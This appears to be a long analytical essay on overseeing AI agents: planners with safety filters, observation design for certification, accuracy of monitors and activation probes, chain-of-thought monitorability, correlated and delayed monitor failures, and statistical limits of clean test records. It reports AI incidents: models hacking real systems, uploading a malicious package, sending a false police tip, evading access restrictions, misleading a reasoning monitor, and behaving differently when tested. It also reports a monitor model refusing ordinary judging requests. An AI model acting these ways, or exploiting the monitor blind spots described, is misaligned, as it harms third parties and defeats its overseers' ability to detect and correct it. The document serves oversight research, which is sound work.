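Later planners address some of these limits. Kim, Thakker and Agha-mohammadi (2019), in *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty*, compound the risk over the whole route. They note that a forward search from the current belief typically covers fewer than 100 steps, while a fast robot can make thousands of decisions in a few seconds. They therefore compute a rough policy in advance, working backwards from the goal, and join it to a short, detailed search from the current belief. *PRISM* (2026) first plans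 a path for the mean and the reduction of the spread separately, then improves both together. It guarantees soundness and completeness in finite time.

### Combining information gathering with a safety filter

A single search that handles progress, safety and information gathering has to use one time step for all three. Vahs and colleagues, whose horizon guarantee came up earlier, point out that safety needs fast reactions while information gathering needs foresight. They divide the work among three controllers:

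- The reference controller heads for the goal as if the estimated position were correct.
- The information-gathering controller changes that command as little as possible while ensuring that a measure of uncertainty falls on average. Once the robot knows its position well enough, this controller lets the reference command through.
- The safety filter then makes the smallest correction that keeps enough of the sample positions out of danger.

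The measure of uncertainty has to account for future observations, since a robot may need to travel before it can observe anything. Vahs and colleagues compute this measure by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for every step on which the robot is still poorly localised. They prove that the exact solution to this problem would have the required properties, but a trained network only approximates that solution.

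The experiments used 100 simulations in each of two environments. In the first, a version of the light-dark problem, the sensor works best right at the edge of the danger zone. In the second, the robot measures only its distance from an antenna.

| Controllers in use | Light-dark: reached goal | Light-dark: stayed safe | Antenna: reached goal | Antenna: stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 51% | 100% | 53% | 37% |
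| Reference and safety filter | 51% | 100% | 5% | 98% |
| Reference and information gathering | 100% | 3% | 97% | 41% |
| All three | 99% | 100% | 95% | 98% |

In the antenna problem, the filter without information gathering kept the robot safe but mostly stuck. Information gathering without the filter led the robot into danger in 97% of light-dark runs, because the best measurements were in the dangerous area. The better of two existing planners reached the goal safely in 56% of light-dark runs, and neither reached it in the antenna problem. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those planners limit an expected cost instead of a probability.

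Postponing the measurements shortens the robot's path but reduces safety. In a third environment, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. When the controller allowed uncertainty to fall more slowly, the average path shortened from 7.2 to 4.2 metres, but the share of safe runs dropped from 97% to 88%. Vahs and colleagues also tried a similar task on a real robot that floats on air bearings. It bumped into a wall to locate itself, passed through a narrow corridor and bumped into the wall again before approaching its goal.

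The bumping robot also shows how a safety filter can block the observations that would let the filter loosen its restrictions. With the 1% risk limit between measurements used in the other two environments, the robot would not have moved at all, so Vahs and colleagues raised the limit to 10%. A ten-second run has up to 50 intervals between measurements, and the proven chance of staying safe through all 50 is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The observed safety rates were far higher, but they are test results from one environment.

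Even with a workable limit, the two controllers can block each other. In one run, the information-gathering controller steered the robot towards the danger zone, the filter steered it back, and the robot stood still. Vahs and colleagues resolved this by monitoring the measure of uncertainty. If it stops falling for more than a second, the robot switches to the direction expected to yield the most information, still subject to the filter. This worked in their example, though they don't guarantee that it always will. An overseer can reach the same deadlock if the only informative test is to let the agent act and the risk limit forbids it. Testing the agent in a sandbox can resolve this if the agent behaves there as it would in real use.

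### Observations that discriminate but don't certify

All these planners need a measure of how useful an observation is, and accuracy is a poor one. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) makes this point about monitors that decide when to restart a struggling agent. A monitor may predict failure correctly and still do damage, because a restart gives up the agent's remaining chance of success and the new attempt has only the remaining budget. A less accurate signal can be more useful if it settles a few decisions with large consequences.

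In the earlier example of the two spending accounts, checking only one account could tell two particular states apart but couldn't certify that the total was within the limit. In *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, Wan and colleagues show that an overseer who chooses observations only to tell two states apart can have the same problem. Their example has two unknown quantities and two equally noisy sensors, each measuring one of the quantities.

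Suppose an agent has copied x₁ records from one database and x₂ from another. The next action is safe only if 0.866x₁ + 0.5x₂ is below a limit, where x₁ has the larger weight because records in the first database are more sensitive. The overseer can take a fixed number of noisy counts, and uses a share p of them to measure x₁ and the rest to measure x₂.

One aim might be to distinguish an agent that has copied nothing from one that has copied from both databases in the ratio 0.866 to 0.5. How well the counts separate these two cases depends on

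0.866² × p + 0.5² × (1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

This is largest at p = 1. The two cases differ more in the first database, so each count from it provides more information, and the overseer should ignore the second database.

To certify the action, the overseer needs an upper limit on the weighted sum for whatever the agent may have done. The estimate has to stay below the safety limit by a margin whose square is proportional to

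0.866²/p + 0.5²/(1 − p)

This becomes infinite at p = 1, because an agent that copied only from the second database would not affect the counts. It is smallest at p = 0.866/(0.866 + 0.5), or about 63%.

| Share of counts from the first database | Separation of the two cases (higher is better) | Squared margin for certification (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | infinite |
| 99% | 0.745 | 25.8 |
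| 63% | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The 63/37 split needs about a third more counts than the 100/0 split to tell the two cases apart equally well, but it makes certification possible. With a 99/1 split, which puts very little effort into the second database, the overseer would need almost 14 times as many counts as with 63/37 to get the same margin.

Wan and colleagues also tried this on a constructed model of an industrial machine. The best sensor plan for testing could test one safety condition for a hot restart with about 8 measurements, but could not certify it with any number of measurements. Moving 0.23% of the effort to a full scan made certification possible with 127 measurements. They then looked at every combination of three safety conditions. For every set of sensors they tried, at least 60% of the combinations included a condition that took over ten times as many measurements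 to certify as to test.

For AI oversight, this suggests starting from the facts that an action's safety depends on and checking that some audit, probe or log covers each of them. Benchmarks for monitors mostly reward telling recorded safe runs from unsafe ones, so an overseer who chose observations by benchmark score alone could put them all into the one log that best reveals known attacks. Once every relevant fact has some coverage, Wan and colleagues' optimal design gives extra weight to the conditions closest to their limits. If the overseer doesn't know which conditions will matter, an even spread is a reasonable default. In the two-database example, an even spread makes the margin only 3.5% wider than the best split does, and with r unknown quantities, a suitable general-purpose design widens it by at most a factor of √r.

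The exact split requires normal, independent noise and a safety condition that is a weighted sum. These assumptions rarely hold for AI agents. Wan and colleagues give a counterexample in which danger depends on the square of an unmeasured quantity. Near the estimate, small changes in that quantity make no difference, so the linear calculation adds no margin for it, even though a large value would be disastrous.

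The claim that no number of measurements is enough also holds only if the unmeasured quantity could take any value. If access controls cap how many records the agent can copy from the second database, the overseer can add that cap to the estimate and may still be able to certify the action. A prior over x₂ would also give a finite risk, but the overseer could not test that prior with counts from the first database unless the two quantities were related.

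With only two possible states, as in the running example, certification requires just telling "safe" from "unsafe", so it is the same as discrimination. The α + β + δ bound still applies, since it doesn't assume normal noise. But "unsafe" covers many different states. Whether an agent is following planted instructions or has misread the user's consent is not a quantity that an overseer can weight and add up, so there is no optimal split to calculate. Even so, an overseer who never observes anything that depends on the user's consent can't certify an action that requires that consent.

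## How well current monitors of language models use what they see

A monitor may fail to use most of the evidence in an observation, even when the observation contains all the evidence an overseer needs. Xu measured how far language models fall short of the best possible monitor, using test transcripts with a known total variation distance δ.

### Accuracy against a known ceiling

Each transcript states a personal detail that may belong to the wrong customer, and the monitor has to approve the transcript or block it as a leak. There are 40 kinds of detail, such as a delivery address or a blood group, and each kind has four interchangeable values. Xu defines a monitor's oversight gap as the difference between its balanced accuracy and the ceiling of ½ + δ/2.

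At δ = 0, all nine models score about 50%, the best any monitor could do. At δ = 1, where every leaked value is of the wrong type, a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the requested field scores 100%. The models average 60.9%, and the best reaches 70%. If a monitor's error rates were both 39.1%, a clean reading would lower the probability of "unsafe" from 1% to only 0.64%.

Xu divides a monitor's error into three parts:

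- The irreducible part, ½ − δ/2, is the error that no monitor can avoid.
- The knowledge part is the further error that a monitor can't avoid because it lacks some fact about the world. If δ′ is the largest difference between leaks and correct answers that a monitor with its knowledge could detect, this part is (δ − δ′)/2.
- The utilisation part is whatever remains, which the monitor could have avoided with what it knew.

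In a control experiment that separates the last two, the leaked value is always the same member of the right pool, for example "12 Oak Street" for every leaked address. Anyone who knew this would catch every leak, so δ is again 1, but this information is not available to the monitor.

| Leaked value | δ | Models' average accuracy | Irreducible error | Knowledge error | Utilisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
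| From the same pool, by coin toss | 0 | about 50% | 50% | 0% | about 0% |
| One particular value from the right pool | 1 | 49.8% | 0% | 50% | 0.2% |
| A value of the wrong type | 1 | 60.9% | 0% | 0% | 39.1% |

An overseer can reduce irreducible error only with better observations, and can reduce knowledge error by giving the monitor facts, such as a list of valid values. Better instructions can reduce utilisation error, at least in this test. Xu added a prompt rule telling the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models that took both versions of the test, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. When δ was 0, the rule had no effect, as the ceiling implies.

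The models range from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and include GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek chat model. Much stronger models now exist, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and they may well notice without a hint that a blood group appears in place of an address. Xu found no sign that more capable models had smaller gaps, but a comparison of only nine models could miss all but a strong relationship.

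### Imagined and executed second runs

An overseer can check whether an answer leaks another customer's data by changing that data and running the request again. If the value stated in the answer changes too, it came from that customer's records. Using transcripts with δ = 0, Xu tested whether a monitor needs this second run.

| What the monitor receives | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
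|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor imagines the second run) |
| Transcripts of two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One transcript and the customer's true record | 68.2% | 100% |

An imagined second run adds no observation, so it can't raise the ceiling. The models' guesses were also poor. They repeated the value they had just read in 62% of cases and named the value a real second run would have produced in only 1.2%, compared with 25% for a random pick from the pool. When a model invented a different value, the rule required it to block, but it did so only 15% of the time. Xu also offered the models the answer "cannot verify", which was correct in all of these cases, but they chose it in 12.6%.

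The monitor also misses most of the benefit of a second run if it isn't told what to compare, so the overseer has to supply a comparison procedure along with the extra run.

Real systems word their answers differently each time, so a rule that blocks an answer whenever runs differ would block nearly everything. Comparing only the stated value avoids this. A leak then goes undetected only if the other customers' values happen to match in every run. With four possible values, the probability of this is 25% for two runs and 1.6% for four. The models' accuracy was 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four, almost exactly what this calculation predicts.

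A monitor that compares only one value misses leaks elsewhere in the answer. In Xu's test, it caught 99.7% of leaks in the requested field but only 1.4% of leaks in passing remarks. When the monitor compared everything, it caught 90.4% of the leaks in passing remarks but also blocked 75.7% of clean answers.

Xu derives a formula for this trade-off. Suppose a leak is equally likely to appear in any of m parts of an answer, and each part changes harmlessly between runs with probability q, independently of the others. A monitor that compares s parts then has a balanced accuracy of

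½ × (1 + (s/m) × (1 − q)ˢ)

With 100 parts and a 5% chance of a harmless change in each, accuracy peaks at only 53.6%, when the overseer compares about 20 parts. If the overseer cuts the chance of a harmless change to 0.1% per part, for instance by making the assistant fill in a fixed form, comparing all 100 parts gives 95.2% accuracy. Making answers more repeatable therefore helps much more than choosing carefully which parts to compare.

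The second run worked about as well on transcripts from a real flaw in server software, with 91–93% accuracy. It was less dependable for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. Accuracy there averaged 83.9% but ranged from 50% to 100% across models. GPT-4o mini, which scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50%. Two of seven models also lost up to 39 points when the transcript grew from 2 to 64 turns. An overseer therefore has to test each monitor on the property and transcript length it will be used for.

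### Readings of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published probes for deception that applied a linear formula to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues reproduced the result in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), catching 86.7% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%.

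Newer probes work on agents that carry out long tasks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to recognise statements that a model believes to be false. To apply the probes to an agent, they add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They read the activations once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and use the difference as the score.

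The test agents had a normal task, and in half of the runs they also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. For each of the three largest models, the table gives results at 1% and 5% false alarm rates for the probe that did best at 1%. The last two columns assume that 1% of steps are unsafe.

| Monitored model | Unsafe steps caught at 1% false alarms | Unsafe steps caught at 5% false alarms | Belief after a flag (at 5%) | Belief after a clean reading (at 5%) |
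|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 93.6% | 15.9% | 0.068% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 89.2% | 15.3% | 0.115% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 78.9% | 13.7% | 0.224% |

The monitor in the running example, with rates of 90% and 5%, is therefore realistic for a good probe. The stricter threshold makes a flag more informative and a clean reading less so. For Qwen3.5-397B, it raises the belief after a flag to 42% and the belief after a clean reading to 0.27%.

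These probes did better than most monitors that read only the agent's actions. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best such monitor. The difference was clearer at a 1% false alarm rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught at least 25 percentage points more unsafe steps than Kimi K3 did by reading the transcripts. Claude Opus 5.5 couldn't operate at that rate because it refused, or its provider blocked, about 5% of the requests to judge ordinary steps, and the researchers counted each of these as an alarm.

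An overseer without access to a model's weights can have a second model read the transcript and probe the second model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) does this for Gemini agents, using the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash. Its probe for falsified statements has an AUROC of 97.9%, but at a threshold that falsely flags 2% of neutral turns, it catches 56.8% of deceptive runs. When the false alarm rate is lowered to 1%, it catches only 18.9%.

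The figures for Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes apply to single steps. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 30 steps would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% threshold, and a 26% chance at the 1% threshold. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same steps they used for testing. With more than 13,000 ordinary steps per model, chance should not distort the thresholds much, but a new kind of task could. In a second test environment with longer runs, the original question produced too many false positives, so the researchers replaced it with a more specific one.

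The test also leaves out agents that go wrong without being instructed to. A probe for known falsehoods depends on the model knowing that it is doing something wrong. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website during a hacking exercise because it mistook the company for its fictional target. When Anthropic later asked the model at various points in the transcript whether it was authorised to access the site, it answered "yes" 75% of the time. If the model believed it was authorised, even a perfect lie detector would have flagged nothing.

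A model's internal representations can also depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, and to deny this when asked. Their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false alarm rate. When the model denied the same goal to users of the free service, whom it did not steer, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. Those denials were arguably true in context, but an overseer who tested only the free service would have learned almost nothing about the service for business customers.

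Researchers disagree about whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that matching the probe to the kind of deception raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results suggest that broad training data can provide much of the same benefit, since their probes were still improving when they had used all the data. However, the kind of probe that was best on Qwen3.5-397B caught only 29% of unsafe steps on Nemotron-3 Ultra at the 1% threshold, so an overseer can't assume that a rate measured on one model will hold for another.

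### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads this reasoning may find a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this to work. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, the text must be readable, and it must reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must also catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than one that reads only the actions.

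Some of these conditions are weakening. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that it could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. Detection rates measured on older models may therefore overstate how well monitors work on newer ones.

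OpenAI's tests build on *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues (December 2025). Their suite uses g-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) uses the same score to test whether a monitor notices that something in a model's input has changed its behaviour. In three settings, the monitor's detection rate was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points lower when the influence was implicit than when it was explicit. In the second setting, the score was nearly the same for implicit (0.486) and explicit (0.496) influence, because the higher detection rate for explicit influence came with more false alarms.

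An overseer can't turn such a score into a belief without knowing the two rates behind it. With the 1% prior, a score of 0.496 is compatible with all of the following:

| Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs cleared | Belief after a flag | Belief after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.51% |
| 70.4% | 70.4% | 2.3% | 0.42% |
| 100% | 49.6% | 2.0% | 0% |

So a flag could prove danger or mean almost nothing. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish the share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses, and how much access to the model's reasoning improves the monitor. For a calculation like this one, developers would also need to publish the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

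Even with both rates, the belief would rest on a narrow test. In the negative cases, the influence was present but didn't change the model's behaviour, so they are weak evidence about false alarms on ordinary work. A fourth setting had only 15 such cases. Even if the monitor had cleared all 15, its false alarm rate could still have been as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The test also measures whether the monitor notices an influence, not whether it catches an agent doing damage.

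Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 security incidents gives an example of the latter. During another hacking exercise that was accidentally connected to the internet, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. It wrote repeatedly that its environment was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic later ran a new reasoning monitor on the transcript, the monitor accepted this account and missed the incident, though it caught the other incidents.

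### Whether the channels fail together

Combining monitors of actions, reasoning and activations would be very effective if their errors were independent. Suppose the overseer in the running example adds the Qwen3.5-397B probe to the original monitor, and the probe's 93.6% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate hold for whole runs. After a clean reading from the probe alone, the overseer's belief that the run is unsafe would be 0.068%. Clean readings from both monitors would lower it to 0.007% if their errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.39, as among Kohli's nine language-model judges, the belief would be 0.038%, so adding the original monitor to the probe would cut the risk by less than half. An overseer who refused every run flagged by either monitor would refuse 9.8% of safe runs if the errors were independent and 7.9% if they were correlated.

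Activations can contain information that the text lacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared a model that falsely denies having a certain goal with one that correctly denies having it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, so a monitor that reads only the text can't separate the two models. A probe on the activations flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones, so δ for the activations is at least 0.91.

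But the channels can also share a cause of failure. If a model has wrongly concluded that its targets are simulated, its reasoning will look innocent, and a probe for known falsehoods may also find nothing. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's analysis of activations weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed, so a probe might have helped, but this is much weaker evidence than a measured detection rate.

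Anthropic also tested its other monitors on the three main incidents. The cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers behind auto mode would have blocked two. The auto mode classifiers don't read the agent's reasoning, so they couldn't have been misled the way the reasoning monitor was. If the incident they missed was one the reasoning monitor caught, the two together would have caught all three. But three incidents are far too few to estimate how correlated their misses are.

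Even a proper test needs many unsafe runs. In the example above, the two monitors would both miss 0.64% of unsafe runs if their errors were independent and 3.5% if the correlation were 0.39. A test on 50 unsafe runs would produce no joint misses 73% of the time in the first case and 17% in the second. A test without joint misses is therefore only weak evidence of independence.

In Xu's own work, two leading language models acting as monitors missed the same flaw. Both certified that none of the 40 kinds of transcript in an early version of the benchmark revealed the answer, but the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could therefore beat chance by looking at size alone. A simple statistical test found the flaw, which had invalidated three of Xu's findings.

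Averaging several versions of one monitor removes only the errors that differ between them. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between repetitions, and combining four versions of a detector removed much of it. But detectors lost at least 0.15 in AUROC when applied to new subjects, models or languages, and one fell from 0.77 to 0.48 in another language.

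### Readings that arrive too late

A reading that arrives after a decision can't influence it, so δ is 0 for that decision, however accurate the monitor is. In the running example, if the reading arrives after the run has ended, the risk of harm rises from 0.1% back to the prior of 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe has a small delay because it scores each step after the agent has acted. It can stop a side task that takes several steps, but it can't prevent damage done in the first step.

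Late readings are still useful if the hidden state persists. Suppose a model is unsafe in every run, and the overseer stops it at the first flag. If independent readings arrive before each run, the monitor with the 90% detection rate lets through 0.11 harmful runs on average. A perfect monitor whose readings arrive one run late lets through exactly one, or nine times as many. With a delay of 60 runs, the first monitor would let through about 60, so beyond a short delay, speed matters much more than accuracy.

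Delays can be long in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around access restrictions. Anthropic considers their real-world impact minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it used a Philadelphia police website on 18 July to submit a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. At one run a day, two months corresponds to the 60-run delay in the calculation above.

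Another incident took longer to find. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included the transcript of this incident, which the company found only in August. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. The evidence had been in the company's records for seven months, but nobody had read it, so it was not yet an observation that could inform a decision.

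Some monitors now block actions before they run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running when the company's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the monitor would probably have caught them.

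Delay also distorts the figures an overseer uses to set the prior. Suppose 0.1% of runs cause harm, the system completes 10,000 runs a month, and people take two months to recognise each harmful one. After six months, 60 runs have caused harm but the record shows only 40, so the overseer would estimate the risk at 0.067%. Leaving out the last two months of runs corrects the estimate, but leaves no runs to count for a model released less than two months ago.

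## What clean tests and clean logs can establish

An overseer who doesn't trust the prior can try to estimate the risk from the agent's record. Suppose an agent has completed 10,000 runs, in tests or in real use, with no confirmed harm. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely someone would have been to notice a harmful run, and on whether future runs will resemble past ones.

### A limit on the failure rate

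If runs are independent and each has a chance p of being harmful (a failure), the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.03%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this means a system with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a record.

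The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If the monitor and the people who check its flags together confirm only a share s of failures, the chance of a confirmed failure in each run is sp, and the limit becomes

3 / (ns)

| Share of failures confirmed (s) | 95% limit after 10,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
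| 90% | 0.033% | 3,300 |
| 45% | 0.067% | 6,700 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Unknown | none | no number is enough |

The 45% row describes a monitor that catches 90% of failures and reviewers who recognise half of what it catches. If s is unknown, it could be zero, and the record would then be clean at any failure rate. If the monitor has caught 45 of 50 test failures and reviewers confirm everything it catches, an overseer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the catch rate and another 2.5% for the failure rate. The catch rate is then at least 78%, and after 10,000 clean runs the failure rate is at most 0.047%, with 95% confidence overall.

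The overseer has to measure s on the failures that could still be in the record. In the running example, the monitor also decides which runs go ahead, so every harmful run in the logs is one it missed. If the overseer rereads the logs with the same monitor, the monitor will miss them all again, and s is zero. The overseer needs another way to notice harm, such as customer complaints or comparing files with their backups.

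Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, described earlier, found all four incidents that the company already knew about. Finding four out of four implies a catch rate above 47%, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if unknown incidents are as easy to find as known ones. Known incidents are probably easier to find, since someone had already found them.

More review can raise s, but only up to a point. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish reviewers who slip from reviewers who lack the understanding to recognise a type of failure. Further review can catch failures that a reviewer missed by a slip, but not failures that no reviewer would recognise.

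Logs are also hard to interpret when a monitor has intervened, because they don't show what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give the example of a self-driving car that brakes. A safe outcome doesn't show that the car needed to brake, so analysts have to use the data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also warn that logs that don't distinguish the monitor's missed dangers from its false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

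### Very low failure rates

Doubling the number of clean runs only halves the limit, so establishing a low failure rate takes a very large number of runs. To keep the risk over 100 runs within 0.1%, the overseer must show that the failure rate is no more than about 0.001% per run. That takes 300,000 clean runs with perfect detection, or 1 million if people confirm only 30% of failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made this argument about aircraft, whose critical systems may suffer at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That figure is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But it is far beyond what anyone can test. If an assessor starts by giving every failure rate equal weight, then after t₀ hours without failure the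 probability of lasting another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. An assessor could give it a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours only after watching it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. By the same formula, an agent with 10,000 clean runs has a 99% chance of completing the next 100 without a failure.

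An assessor who starts with more confidence needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to conclude after 1,000 clean hours that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To do so, the assessor must have given it a 45.8% chance before the test began, so the testing added only about four percentage points.

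A developer's track record helps little for the same reason. If a development method has produced n safe systems out of n, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next system is also safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe systems, the eleventh still has a one in twelve chance of being unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

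Developers also change their systems, which weakens the evidence from earlier runs. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests can support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. Even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes. An overseer who adds up clean runs from several versions of a model therefore has to argue that the changes between them didn't matter.

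### Cautious use of prior evidence

Developers usually know something before testing starts, for example that an agent has limited access or that an earlier version did well. A standard Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a statement that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000". The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior that agrees with this statement.

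Zhao and colleagues prove which prior is the worst. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most some goal g, and let p be the higher limit that they want to claim. With no failures, the worst prior gives probability θ to a failure rate of exactly g and the rest to a rate just above p. This makes a good system as likely as possible to have failed by now, and a bad system as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean runs, confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

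θ(1 − g)ⁿ / (θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose g is 0.001% and the overseer wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. With perfect detection, this requires:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 0.001% | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 90% | 755 |

The classical method, which uses no prior, requires 2,995 runs. An overseer who is 80% sure at the start needs just over half as many, while one who is only 10% sure needs far more than 2,995. The number also depends on how reliably people detect failures. An overseer who starts 80% sure needs about 1,750 runs if people confirm 90% of failures and about 5,250 if they confirm 30%.

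The result is conservative only for the claim the assessor used to choose the worst prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that different claims have different worst priors. After the 1,574 clean runs in the example, the prior above gives a 0.57% chance of at least one failure in the next 100 runs. A prior that puts the bad systems at a failure rate of 0.068% instead of 0.1% gives 0.62%, so it is more conservative for that claim. But under that prior, the overseer would be certain that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

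The method also assumes that runs are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that without this assumption, more clean runs can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. Suppose the overseer is 80% sure that failures are independent and occur once in 100,000 runs. They assign the other 20% to the possibility that the system either fails every run or never fails, with a 0.5% chance that it fails every run. Such an all-or-nothing system has a 99.5% chance of a clean record of any length. A system with independent failures has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 runs without one. After 300,000 clean runs, the overseer's confidence in the low failure rate would therefore drop from 80% to 17%.

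In that example the overseer could at least conclude that the agent was unlikely to fail later, because an all-or-nothing system that has worked once will keep working. One success does not support the same conclusion about an AI system whose behaviour depends on its situation.

### Behaviour that is rare in tests but common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies systems that misbehave only on certain inputs, called triggers. For example, a self-driving car might fail only in snow. If it rarely snowed during testing, the test results would look good, but a customer in a snowy region would encounter the trigger on nearly every trip.

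Let t be the frequency of triggers in tests and u their frequency in use. Let L be the difference in average loss between triggered and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that is identical except on triggers, where it behaves unsafely. An evaluator runs m random tests and estimates the model's risk in use:

1. The chance that none of the tests contains a trigger is at least (1 − t)ᵐ.
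2. In that case, both models give the same results, so the evaluator has to give both the same estimate.
3. The true risks of the two models differ by at least uL, so no single estimate can be close to both.

It follows that for at least one of the two models, the evaluator's average error is at least

(uL/4) × (1 − t)ᵐ

The argument is closely related to the α + β + δ bound, but applies to an estimate instead of a decision. Srivastava's bound could be twice as high. If both models get the same estimate, the two errors add up to at least uL, so their average is at least uL/2, and Srivastava's proof uses only half of that average.

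Suppose triggers occur once in 100,000 tests but once in 100 real runs, and that every trigger leads to harm. After 10,000 tests, Srivastava's bound on the average error is 0.23%. The unsafe model has a 90% chance of producing a clean record. An overseer who applied the 3/n rule to that record would report a failure rate of at most 0.03%, although the true rate in real runs is 1%.

Seeing a trigger at least once with 95% probability takes about 300,000 random tests. If people recognise only 30% of the failures, confirming at least one with the same probability takes about a million tests. If the model can recognise every test, as Santos-Grueiro's two-faced model can, then t, the chance that a test sets off the trigger, is zero and no number of tests is enough.

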